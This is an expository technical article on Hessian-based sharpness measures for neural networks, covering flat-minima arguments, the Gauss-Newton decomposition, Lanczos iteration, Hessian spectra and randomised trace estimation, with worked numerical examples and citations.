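# Hessian-based sharpness measures for neural networks: how they are computed and how well they predict generalisation

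## What is the Hessian of a training loss, and why might it say anything about generalisation?

A neural network uses a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Training searches for weights that make the network's average error on a fixed set of examples small. This average error, as a function of the weights w, is the training loss L(w). The goal is low error on examples outside that set, which the test loss measures. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. Two networks can fit the same training data equally well and still have very different gaps, so we can't tell from the training loss alone which one generalises better.

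The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. It describes how the loss curves around the point where training stopped. Since the 1990s researchers have suspected that this curvature is related to generalisation, and that a network in a wide, flat basin should do better on new data than one in a narrow, sharp basin. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still treat the idea as a heuristic and call the relationship subtle. To test it, researchers usually reduce the Hessian to a single number. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) names the largest eigenvalue as a common choice; the trace and the Frobenius norm are two others.

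### Slope and curvature with two weights

The smallest network with two layers has one weight in each. It multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂. Give it one training example, with input 1 and target 1, and the squared error is

L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂ − 1)².

The loss is zero on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) uses this loss to illustrate that minima near (1, 1) are flat and those close to the axes are sharp.

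The gradient is the vector of first derivatives, here 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ and 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₁. It points in the direction of steepest increase and is zero at a minimum. The Hessian H has one row and one column per weight. Its diagonal entries here are 2w₂² and 2w₁², and both off-diagonal entries are 4w₁w₂ − 2. At (1, 1), all four entries equal 2.

An eigenvector of H is a direction v that the matrix only stretches, so that Hv = λv. The stretch factor λ is its eigenvalue, and it equals the curvature of the loss along v. At (1, 1) the direction (1, 1) has eigenvalue 4 and the direction (1, −1), which runs along the hyperbola, has eigenvalue 0. At another minimum, (4, ¼), the larger eigenvalue is about 32. (Both points give the same network output for every input, which is awkward for the whole approach and gets its own section later.)

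Curvature matters because of Taylor's theorem. For a small change d in the weights, the loss changes by the gradient times d plus a term in the second derivatives. At a minimum the gradient term drops out:

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + ½ d·Hd.

A step of length ε along an eigenvector therefore raises the loss by about ½λε². A step of 0.1 in the steepest direction raises it by about 0.02 at (1, 1) and about 0.16 at (4, ¼). The formula holds only for small steps from a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A stationary point may not be a minimum. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) note a widespread view that networks converge to stationary points that are not true minima. At such points, some eigenvalues are negative, and a small step along their eigenvectors lowers the loss.

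### Three numbers from one matrix

A network with n weights has a Hessian with n² entries and n eigenvalues. In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) work with networks of up to about 134 million weights. The Hessian of a network that size has about 18 quadrillion entries, so it is appealing to use a surrogate, a single number that stands in for sharpness and takes little compute.

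Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Its eigenvalues are 4, along (1, 1), and 2, along (1, −1).

- The top eigenvalue, λ_max, is 4.
- The trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, is 6. It also equals the sum of the diagonal entries, 3 + 3.
- The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, is √(16 + 4) ≈ 4.47. Squaring and adding the four entries of the matrix gives the same 20.

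The largest eigenvalue λ_max, the trace and the Frobenius norm summarise curvature in different ways. If a step in the weights has length ε, the largest possible rise in the loss is ½λ_maxε². *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this relation to connect curvature with the worst loss inside a small ball. If the step is random, with independent components of mean zero and variance σ², the average rise is ½σ² times the trace. The Frobenius norm includes every eigenvalue but gives the large ones more weight by squaring them, and it lies between λ_max and the trace when no eigenvalue is negative. In the two-weight network, all three are equal at a minimum because only one eigenvalue is nonzero. In real networks, which have a few large eigenvalues and many near zero, they can differ widely.

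### What the Hessian is made of

The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, and the chain rule splits the Hessian accordingly. Write z for the outputs on the training examples, J for the matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the weights, and H_z for the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then, as Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, set it out,

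H = JᵀH_zJ + (∇_z L)·(∇²_w z).

The first part is the Gauss-Newton term. It depends only on the gradients of the outputs and the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, and it has no negative eigenvalues for squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification). The second part multiplies the second derivatives of the outputs by ∇_z L, which measures how wrong the outputs are. This part can have eigenvalues of either sign, and it is zero when the network fits the training data exactly.

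In the two-weight network, the second term has zeros on the diagonal and 2(w₁w₂ − 1), twice the error, off the diagonal. On the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, the error is zero, so the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton term. At the origin, the output gradients are zero, so the Gauss-Newton term is zero and the Hessian equals the second term. The error there is −1, which gives eigenvalues of 2 and −2, so the origin is a saddle.

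*Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) proves that, when the loss is half the sum of squared residuals, the Gauss-Newton term differs from H by at most a constant times the sum of the absolute residuals. The constant is an upper bound on the curvature of any single residual.

Once a network fits its data, its Hessian in effect measures how strongly its outputs on the training examples respond to each weight. This is the most concrete reason to expect curvature to be related to generalisation. Before the network fits its data, the Hessian's second term can also matter. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) cites earlier work in which the Gauss-Newton term closely tracked the full Hessian during training, but Dauphin and colleagues found a case where the second term makes a difference. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on the size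 of the gradient, using two activation functions, ReLU and the smoother GELU. Without the penalty, both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. As the penalty grew, the GELU networks improved and the ReLU networks got worse, which Dauphin and colleagues trace to the second term. Naganuma and colleagues state that the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the full Hessian for networks built from linear layers and piecewise linear activations. This cannot be right when the fit is imperfect. The two-weight network has only linear layers, yet it still has a second term because weights in different layers multiply each other.

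### Why a flat minimum might lose less

The usual argument for flat minima starts from the fact that training and test examples come from the same source. Their loss surfaces should then look alike, apart from small differences due to sampling. Suppose the test loss is a copy of the training loss, displaced sideways by a small vector Δ. A network that sits at the minimum of the training loss then sits a distance ‖Δ‖ from the minimum of the test loss, and the second-order expansion gives the price, which *ZENITH* (2026) writes as

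test loss − training loss ≤ ½ λ_max‖Δ‖².

With the same shift, a sharper minimum has a higher ceiling on its loss.

There is some evidence that the test loss is a displaced copy of the training loss. *Asymmetric Valleys* (He, Huang and Yuan, 2019) plotted both losses along one line through the trained weights of a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a data set of small images. With the vertical offset between the curves removed, the largest mismatch was 0.223, and sliding one curve sideways by 0.4 cut it to 0.0335. Other lines, models and data sets gave similar results. But these are one-dimensional slices of a space with a great many dimensions. He, Huang and Yuan also found directions in every network they examined along which the loss rises more than twice as steeply on one side as on the other, which a quadratic cannot represent because it is symmetric.

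This picture assumes that the two surfaces share a shape and a Hessian, that any vertical offset between them can be ignored, and that Δ is small enough for the expansion to hold. Most importantly, it assumes that Δ is about the same for the networks being compared, whatever their curvature. Curvature alone doesn't determine the size or direction of the shift, and Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) conclude in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* that estimates of the gap based only on curvature are bound to fail in some cases.

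The Takeuchi information criterion estimates the gap between test and training loss as Tr(H⁻¹C)/N, where H is the Hessian, N is the number of training examples and C measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. Because the Hessian is inverted, more curvature means a smaller gap at fixed noise. In a single direction with curvature h and gradient variance c, sampling noise moves the minimum by about √(c/N)/h, so the minimum shifts less in a steep direction. The shift raises the test loss by ½h times its square, or c/(2Nh). The training loss at its own minimum is too low by the same amount, which makes the gap c/(Nh). If noise and curvature are equal in every direction, they cancel and the gap is the number of weights divided by N. For sharp minima to generalise worse on this account, the gradient noise has to grow faster than the curvature.

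In tests on small networks and shrunken greyscale images, Thomas and colleagues found that the criterion followed the gap closely, while the trace of the Hessian correlated with it much more weakly. Naganuma and colleagues tested the criterion on more than 5,000 networks. It correlated with the gap for networks close to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that training barely changes its internal features. Outside that regime the correlation disappeared. The criterion therefore cannot replace sharpness in general, but it does show how much we must assume for the simple shift argument to hold.

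### The description-length argument

An older case for flatness needs no test surface. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, began in the mid-1990s from the precision with which one has to write the weights down. Fix a tolerable training error. Around the trained weights, draw a box with half-width Δwᵢ along each weight's axis, such that all the weights can move anywhere inside the box together without exceeding that error. The number of bits needed to specify the weights is then, up to a constant,

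B = Σᵢ −log Δwᵢ.

With logarithms to base 2, doubling a half-width saves one bit. *Flat Minima* (1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of nearly constant error, so a flat minimum has a short description. By the minimum-description-length principle, simpler descriptions of the data tend to generalise better, so flat minima should too.

This version measures the logarithm of curvature, so it does not quite lead to λ_max, the trace or the Frobenius norm. For a single weight with curvature h and a tolerated loss increase of E, the acceptable range has half-width √(2E/h). Specifying the weight therefore takes ½ log₂ h bits plus a constant, and quadrupling the curvature adds one bit. One extremely steep direction among millions barely changes the total, whereas λ_max depends on that direction alone.

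Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also built a training method that minimises error plus a multiple of B. On a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where the lowest possible error rate is 9.27%, their method came within 0.25 percentage points of that limit in all ten runs. Ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 points above it. However, the method also switched off nearly all the hidden units, so the smaller network may explain as much of the gain as flatness does. The theory also assumes that minima of the training error lie close to weights that are good for the true relation, and that the true relation does not require very precise weights. Dinh and colleagues think the assumptions and approximations are strong enough to cast doubt on how widely the argument applies.

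### How curvature became a candidate predictor

The idea drew wide attention again because of a practical problem. Training computes each step from a batch of examples, and larger batches make better use of parallel hardware, but practitioners had noticed that they often produced worse networks. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 and again with batches of a tenth of the training data, each time until the loss stopped improving. Computing eigenvalues took too much computation, so they searched a small box around the trained weights for the highest loss and recorded the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss. For a small enough box, this number relates to λ_max.

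| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
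| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

The large-batch networks were worse in every row, and their minima were roughly 9 to 220 times as sharp. The loss around those minima rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space in one example. The authors' explanation was that the noise in small batches knocks training out of narrow basins. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) rightly separates this claim about where training ends up from the claim that flat minima generalise better. Only the second claim is relevant to whether measured curvature predicts generalisation.

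The evidence for that second claim was weaker than the table suggests. Only batch size varied within each row, so anything else that batch size affects could be the cause. Keskar and colleagues also reported a result that counts against the claim. When they trained on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% with large batches and 89.8% with small ones, yet the sharpness of the large-batch minimum was still 469. Within a year, *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributed the accuracy loss to too few weight updates, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 and no loss of accuracy. These results show that large batches do not inherently reduce accuracy, but they leave open whether sharpness predicts generalisation, because the improved training methods might also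 have found flatter minima.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) separate two claims that discussions of flatness tend to conflate. The strong claim is that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation, so that ranking trained models from flattest to sharpest nearly ranks them from best to worst on new data. The weak claim is only that the flattest models generalise well. A sharp network that does well on new data is therefore evidence against only the strong claim, while a very flat network that does badly is evidence against both. Andriushchenko and colleagues test the claims only among models with the same architecture and training examples, because changing either produces a different loss surface, and the geometric argument gives no reason to expect curvatures on different surfaces to be comparable.

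## How does Lanczos iteration find the steepest directions without building the Hessian?

A network with ten million weights is small by today's standards, but its Hessian H has 10¹⁴ entries. At four bytes per entry, that is 400 terabytes, or about half that if each pair of equal entries is stored once. Finding all the eigenvalues of an explicit n × n matrix also takes on the order of n³ operations, here 10²¹. Lanczos iteration instead works with a few dozen vectors that have one number per weight and take only 40 megabytes each. It uses the Hessian only through products Hv for given vectors v, which can be computed efficiently without forming H.

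### Hessian-vector products

Barak Pearlmutter published an exact method in 1994. Let g be the gradient of the training loss and v a fixed vector. The dot product g·v is a single number, the slope of the loss along v. It depends on the weights, so it has a gradient of its own. Because v is constant, that gradient is

∇(g·v) = Hv.

In the two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², if v = (1, 0), then g·v is the first entry of the gradient, 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂. Its derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are 2w₂² and 4w₁w₂ − 2. These form the first column of H, which equals Hv.

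The software that trains the network can carry out both differentiations. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, put the cost of the second one at a single gradient backpropagation, so a Hessian-vector product costs a small multiple of a gradient. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoid the second differentiation. They move the weights a small distance ε forwards and backwards along v and compare the gradients:

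Hv ≈ [g(w + εv) − g(w − εv)] / 2ε.

This takes two ordinary gradient computations. It is only approximate, but it works with training software that spreads a large model over many processors.

In both versions, H is the Hessian of the average loss over the examples used to compute the gradient. For the Hessian of the whole training loss, each Hessian-vector product needs a pass through the whole training set, and these passes take up nearly all the computing time. An algorithm therefore has to keep the number of products small.

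### Power iteration

The simplest algorithm that uses only Hessian-vector products is power iteration. It starts with a random vector v, then repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales it to length 1. Any starting vector is a sum of components along the eigenvectors of H, and each product multiplies each component by its eigenvalue. After k products, the component along the steepest direction has grown by a factor of (λ_max/λ₂)ᵏ relative to the next one, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue. So v turns towards the top eigenvector, and v·Hv estimates λ_max.

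Yao and colleagues use power iteration to compute the top eigenvalues in their software package. This method is easy to program, but it converges to the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, which may be negative. It also discards every vector except the latest, although computing each one takes a pass through the data.

### From power iteration to Lanczos

Power iteration with m products estimates λ_max from a single vector, Hᵐ⁻¹v. Lanczos iteration uses the whole space spanned by v, Hv, H²v, …, Hᵐ⁻¹v, called the Krylov space, and finds the unit vector x in it for which x·Hx is largest. That largest value is its estimate of λ_max. In exact arithmetic the estimate never exceeds λ_max, so it is at least as accurate as power iteration's estimate from the same number of products.

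To search the space, the algorithm builds perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂, …, q_m as axes, because the raw vectors all turn towards the top eigenvector and soon become nearly parallel. To get q_{j+1}, it multiplies q_j by H, subtracts the result's components along q₁, …, q_j, and rescales what is left to unit length.

For a general matrix this means j subtractions at step j. For a symmetric matrix nearly all of them are unnecessary, as Chen (2024), in *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions*, shows. The component of Hq_j along an earlier vector q_i is q_i·Hq_j. Because H is symmetric, this equals Hq_i·q_j. But Hq_i is a combination of q₁, …, q_{i+1} only, and q_j is perpendicular to all of those unless i is j − 1 or j. Only two subtractions remain, which leaves a recurrence with three terms:

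Hq_j = β_{j−1}q_{j−1} + α_jq_j + β_jq_{j+1}.

The numbers α and β form a small m × m matrix T, with α₁, …, α_m on the diagonal, β₁, …, β_{m−1} on the diagonals directly above and below it, and zeros everywhere else. T is the projection of the Hessian onto the Krylov space, T = QᵀHQ, where Q is the matrix with columns q₁, …, q_m. The eigenvalues of T are called Ritz values, and the largest is the estimate of λ_max.

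The whole algorithm is short:

1. Draw a random vector v with one entry per weight. Set q₁ = v/‖v‖ and β₀ = 0.
2. Compute z = Hq_j with one Hessian-vector product.
3. Set α_j = q_j·z.
4. Subtract α_jq_j and β_{j−1}q_{j−1} from z.
5. Optionally, subtract whatever components z still has along q₁, …, q_j. (With exact arithmetic there would be none.)
6. Set β_j = ‖z‖. If it is zero, stop. Otherwise set q_{j+1} = z/β_j.
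7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there are m values of α, then compute the eigenvalues of T. If y is an eigenvector of T, then Qy approximates an eigenvector of H.

### A worked example

Take the matrix H = diag(10, 1, 0), which has the eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0, and start from q₁ = (1, 1, 1)/√3.

The first product is Hq₁ = (10, 1, 0)/√3, so α₁ = (10 + 1 + 0)/3 = 3.667. Subtracting α₁q₁ leaves (6.333, −2.667, −3.667)/√3. The length of this vector is β₁ = 4.497, and dividing by it gives q₂ = (0.813, −0.342, −0.471). The second product gives α₂ = q₂·Hq₂ = 6.729. After two steps, T has the rows (3.667, 4.497) and (4.497, 6.729), and its Ritz values are 9.95 and 0.45.

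Power iteration with the same two products turns (1, 1, 1) into (10, 1, 0) and then (100, 1, 0). Its estimate is the dot product of the last two vectors divided by the squared length of (10, 1, 0), which is 1001/101 = 9.91. This is off by 0.09, while the Lanczos estimate is off by 0.05.

The third step adds β₂ = 0.857 and α₃ = 0.604. The Krylov space now fills all three dimensions, so the Ritz values are exactly the eigenvalues of H, 10, 1 and 0. After two steps, the lower Ritz value was 0.45, which is not an eigenvalue but lies between 0 and 1 and approximated both.

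### Time and memory

Granziol, Wan and Garipov (2019), in *Deep Curvature Suite*, give the running time as proportional to mn(N + m), for m steps, n weights and N training examples. The mnN term comes from the Hessian-vector products. The m²n term comes from the optional step 5 and is comparatively small when N is much larger than m. Computing the eigenvalues of T takes almost no time. In two runs on language models, Granziol and Juarev found that everything besides the Hessian-vector product added less than 2% to the time of a step.

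Granziol and colleagues measured 27.9 seconds per Lanczos step for VGG-16, an image classifier with 15.3 million weights, on the CIFAR-100 data set with one consumer graphics card. At that rate, a hundred steps take about 47 minutes. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) reports that a 90-step run for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which has over a million images, took about half as long as training the network.

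Without step 5, the iteration only needs to store the last three vectors, which take up 120 megabytes for a network with ten million weights. If step 5 is included, or if the eigenvectors are needed, all m vectors have to stay in memory, which takes 4 gigabytes for a hundred steps.

### Why the extremes converge first

Every vector in the Krylov space is a linear combination of v, Hv, H²v and so on, so it can be written as p(H)v for some polynomial p. Applying p(H) to v multiplies its component along each eigenvector by p(λ), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. To isolate the top eigenvector, we want a polynomial that is large at λ_max and small at every other eigenvalue.

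With two products, the polynomial is a straight line. In the example, power iteration uses the line x, which multiplies the three components by 10, 1 and 0. Lanczos finds the best line for the purpose, x − 0.447, which multiplies them by 9.55, 0.55 and −0.45. This makes the top component slightly smaller but spreads the rest more evenly, so the two unwanted components together have about half the squared length.

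With m Hessian-vector products, the polynomial has degree m − 1. Even a polynomial of moderate degree can stay tiny across an interval and grow rapidly just outside it (the Chebyshev polynomials do this best), so an eigenvalue that is well separated from an interval crowded with other eigenvalues is easy to find. Isolating an eigenvalue inside that interval takes a very high degree, because the polynomial must be large there and almost zero at the eigenvalues close by.

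After m products, the error in λ_max is at most the width of the spectrum times tan²φ times a factor that shrinks with m, where φ is the angle between the starting vector and the top eigenvector. Granziol and colleagues reproduce the following factors from Golub and Van Loan's textbook, for a smallest eigenvalue of zero.

| λ_max/λ₂ | Products | Factor for Lanczos | Factor for power iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
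| 1.5 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.5 | 20 | 7.4 × 10⁻²² | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.1 | 10 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| 1.1 | 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.027 |
| 1.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 1.01 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.69 |

The factors have to be small to offset tan²φ, which is roughly n because a random vector in n dimensions has about 1/n of its squared length along any one eigenvector. The VGG-16 network had 15.3 million weights, and its λ_max of 6.89 was about three times the next eigenvalues, which were near 2.3. With these values, ten products bring the Lanczos bound below a billionth of λ_max, while the bound for power iteration is still about 4% of λ_max.

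When the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal, the bounds greatly overstate the error in the computed eigenvalue. If the second is 1% below the largest, mistaking one for the other gives an error of only 1%. The computed direction is less reliable, because it may be a mixture of the two corresponding eigenvectors.

### Bulk and outliers

Lanczos iteration works well on neural networks because of how their Hessian eigenvalues are distributed. In trained classifiers, almost all the eigenvalues lie in a bulk near zero, and a few outliers lie far above it.

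In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) trained networks small enough that they could compute every eigenvalue. The networks had 18 to 434 weights and learned to separate two clusters of points in a plane. Two eigenvalues were well above the rest, and larger networks only added more eigenvalues at and around zero. When the clusters overlapped more, the top two eigenvalues grew. The large eigenvalues therefore seemed to depend on the data, and the number near zero on the size of the network.

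Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, varied the number of clusters. With 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 clusters, the number of eigenvalues above the visible gap exactly matched the number of clusters. They explain this using the Gauss-Newton term. For a network with one output, this term is a sum of matrices, each built from the output gradient of one training example and each with a single nonzero eigenvalue. If the examples of a class have nearly the same output gradients, their matrices are nearly equal, so the sum has only about as many large eigenvalues as there are classes.

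Vardan Papyan used Lanczos to study larger networks. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) splits the Hessian of VGG11, an 11-layer image classifier, into its two terms. On the training data, the outliers came from the Gauss-Newton term and most of the bulk came from the other term. Papyan's *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019) traces the outliers to structure in the derivatives of the outputs. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reports that the number of outliers often equals the number of classes. Some papers count one fewer, and *Hessian Surgery* (2026) gives a reason. With C classes, in Papyan's theory, C − 1 directions contrast the classes with one another, and all have large eigenvalues. The remaining direction is common to all classes, and its eigenvalue can be small enough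 to fall within the bulk.

The match with the number of classes is a tendency and not a law. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, but in their VGG-16 network Granziol and colleagues describe one outlier at 6.89 and three near 2.3, above a bulk that ends at about 1. (In language models the large eigenvalues can run into the thousands, because each word fragment in the vocabulary acts as a class.)

Ghorbani and colleagues found a larger exception in networks with batch normalisation, a type of layer that shifts and rescales each unit's values by their mean and spread over the current batch. They computed spectra for networks with up to tens of millions of weights and confirmed that more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues are close to zero. They also added batch normalisation to networks that lacked it and removed it from networks that had it. Strong outliers lay far from the bulk in the networks without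 batch normalisation but were almost absent in the networks with it.

λ_max alone can't show whether the largest eigenvalue is an outlier, because that depends on the size of the other eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues trained a 32-layer network with batch normalisation, but took the mean and spread from the full data set instead of the current batch. The strong outliers came back and training became much slower, while λ_max stayed about the same as with ordinary batch normalisation. Batch normalisation also doesn't always make the loss flatter in absolute terms. When Yao and colleagues removed it from residual networks, the Hessian became larger in the 32- and 38-layer networks but smaller in the 20-layer one.

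When the outliers are weaker, the gaps are smaller and Lanczos needs more steps. Lanczos also uses some of its steps on the most negative eigenvalues, because they too are at an extreme of the spectrum. Sagun and colleagues found in 2017 that the negative eigenvalues left after training were much smaller than the outliers. Ghorbani and colleagues saw the same on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where their ResNet-18 did not fit the data perfectly. On ImageNet, the absolute values of the negative eigenvalues added up to 0.434, compared with 0.449 for the positive ones.

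### How many eigenvalues can be nonzero?

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argues that most of the bulk has to be exactly zero. For a feed-forward classifier near zero loss, the argument limits the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, to

4 × classes × (neurons + inputs).

The number of weights grows much faster than this, since every pair of neurons in adjacent layers can have its own weight. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with 10 classes, 13,416 neurons and 16 million weights, Granziol calculates a rank of at most 577,600, so at least 96.39% of the eigenvalues would be zero. That bound implies 1,024 inputs, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, because each of its 32 × 32 pixels has three colour values. Correcting the count raises the bound to 659,520 and lowers the minimum share of zeros only slightly, to 95.9%.

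The derivation is loose because it writes each output as a sum of products of weights and inputs, as if there were no activation functions between the layers. In a real network, different examples switch different units on and off, so a sum over many examples can have a higher rank than the formula allows. Sagun and colleagues' reasoning gives a firmer limit for the Gauss-Newton term, which has at most one nonzero eigenvalue for each output of each training example. For CIFAR-10, the limit is 10 × 50,000 = 500,000, or about 3% of the number of weights. This limit doesn't cover the second term of the Hessian, but it is close to the estimate from the looser derivation.

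Granziol checked the bound with Lanczos by using the Ritz value closest to zero to represent all the zero eigenvalues. The bound mostly held. Where it failed, a second Ritz value lay very near the first, which split the count of zero eigenvalues between the two. As Granziol notes, taking more or fewer Lanczos steps can change the result, so the check can't distinguish zero eigenvalues from tiny ones.

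### Ghost eigenvalues

The three-term recurrence relies on each new vector being automatically perpendicular to all the earlier ones, which stops being true when the computer rounds numbers. Chen gives an example in which the largest eigenvalues of a matrix are 1000.00, 588.17 and 345.97. Lanczos without step 5 returned 1000.00 three times, followed by 588.17 twice. The extra copies are called ghost eigenvalues, and they don't correspond to additional eigenvalues of the matrix.

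Rounding errors make Lanczos iteration find the same eigenvector more than once. After the algorithm has found the top eigenvector, all later vectors should be perpendicular to it, but rounding leaves a tiny component along it. Each further product with H multiplies this component by the largest eigenvalue, and after enough steps the component is so large that the algorithm finds the eigenvector again. Chris Paige showed in the 1970s that the vectors lose their perpendicularity just when a Ritz value converges.

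Ghosts, the repeated copies of eigenvalues, do not spoil the estimate of λ_max, because Paige also proved that the Ritz values stay inside the true range of the spectrum, up to a very small error. Chen considers the widespread fear of the plain recurrence often unfounded. But ghosts would distort a count of outliers meant for comparison with the number of classes, and they use up steps that could otherwise help resolve the rest of the spectrum.

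The remedy is re-orthogonalisation, step 5 of the algorithm. Granziol and colleagues and Ghorbani and colleagues both apply it against all earlier vectors at every step. Selective and partial re-orthogonalisation skip some of these subtractions. The full version uses few computing resources for a few dozen steps on a network of moderate size, but in long runs it uses more than any other part of the algorithm. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, ran 1,200 steps on a language model with 150 million weights. The plain recurrence lost accuracy at around step 100, and higher numerical precision did not help. They stored all the vectors instead, which took about 750 gigabytes spread over 16 processors.

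### What a few dozen steps leave unresolved

The m Ritz values produced by m steps of Lanczos are spread across the spectrum, so they are not generally the m largest eigenvalues. Granziol and colleagues call the common belief that they are a misconception, and illustrate this with a random matrix of 10,000 rows. After 30 steps, the 30 Ritz values extended down to the most negative end of the spectrum and did not match the top 30 eigenvalues even roughly. In another test, they built a matrix of 1,000 rows with a bulk and outliers of known size. Five steps found the largest eigenvalue, the smallest one and the peak at zero, but missed outliers near 20 and 30. Thirty steps also recovered the shape of the bulk. Flipping the sign of the matrix and adding a constant lets power iteration reach the other end of the spectrum, but doesn't help Lanczos because the Krylov space stays the same.

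*Hessian Surgery* lists the "top 10" eigenvalues of a ResNet-50 from a single run of ten Lanczos steps on 128 examples. Eight of the Ritz values, from 828.6 down to 20.5, are clear outliers. Another is close to zero, and the last is −1.1, which the paper attributes to noise. But ten steps produce only ten Ritz values for the whole spectrum, including its negative end. If all ten Hessian-vector products used the same examples, the Hessian on those examples has an eigenvalue of about −1.1 or lower.

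Inside the bulk, a Ritz value represents a whole group of eigenvalues, as 0.45 did for 0 and 1 in the worked example. Meterez and colleagues use the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λ_max/m². With 30 steps, the method cannot separate eigenvalues below about λ_max/900, which in most networks includes nearly all of them. The rule also explains why 37% of the estimated spectrum of VGG-16 appeared to be negative after 100 steps. Almost all of this share belonged to one Ritz value at −0.0003, which is closer to zero than that run's resolution limit of about 0.0007. The Ritz value represents millions of eigenvalues too close to zero for the method to separate, so its minus sign is not evidence that they are negative. Random starting vectors can still recover the overall density of the bulk, but not the individual eigenvalues in it.

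## How are the top eigenvalue, the trace and the Frobenius norm estimated?

The largest Ritz value from a Lanczos run, θ₁, is an estimate of the top eigenvalue, λ_max. The trace is the sum of all n eigenvalues of the Hessian, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares. These sums can have millions of terms, so adding up a few dozen Ritz values or their squares does not estimate them. Multiplying the Hessian by random vectors gives estimates of both sums, often from a handful of products.

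### The trace from random probes

Draw a vector v whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute Hv with one Hessian-vector product. Written out in entries,

v·Hv = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢvᵢ² + Σ_{i≠j} Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ.

On average each vᵢ² is 1 and each product vᵢvⱼ is 0, so what remains is the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the trace. The Hutchinson estimator averages this quantity over s random vectors, or probes:

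Tr(H) ≈ (1/s) Σₖ vₖ·Hvₖ.

Computing the trace of an n × n Hessian exactly would take n Hessian-vector products, one for each diagonal entry. In *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) attribute the modern form of randomised trace estimation to work by Girard and Hutchinson in the late 1980s.

If the entries of v are Gaussian, the size of the error follows in two lines. A Gaussian vector has the same distribution along any set of perpendicular axes, so its components gᵢ along the eigenvectors of H are also independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Therefore v·Hv = Σλᵢgᵢ². The square of a standard Gaussian number has variance 2, which gives

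Var(v·Hv) = 2Σλᵢ² = 2‖H‖_F².

The Frobenius norm determines how noisy the trace estimate is. Averaging over s probes divides the variance by s, so one more correct digit takes a hundred times as many probes.

For the matrix diag(10, 1, 0) from the Lanczos example, the trace is 11 and one Gaussian probe has a standard deviation of √202 ≈ 14.2. The estimate is nearly useless because a single eigenvalue accounts for most of the trace. A spectrum closer to that of a trained classifier might have ten eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.001. Its trace is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 and its squared Frobenius norm is 1,000 + 1 = 1,001. One Gaussian probe then has a standard deviation of about 45, or 4% of the trace, and averaging ten probes reduces this to 1.3%.

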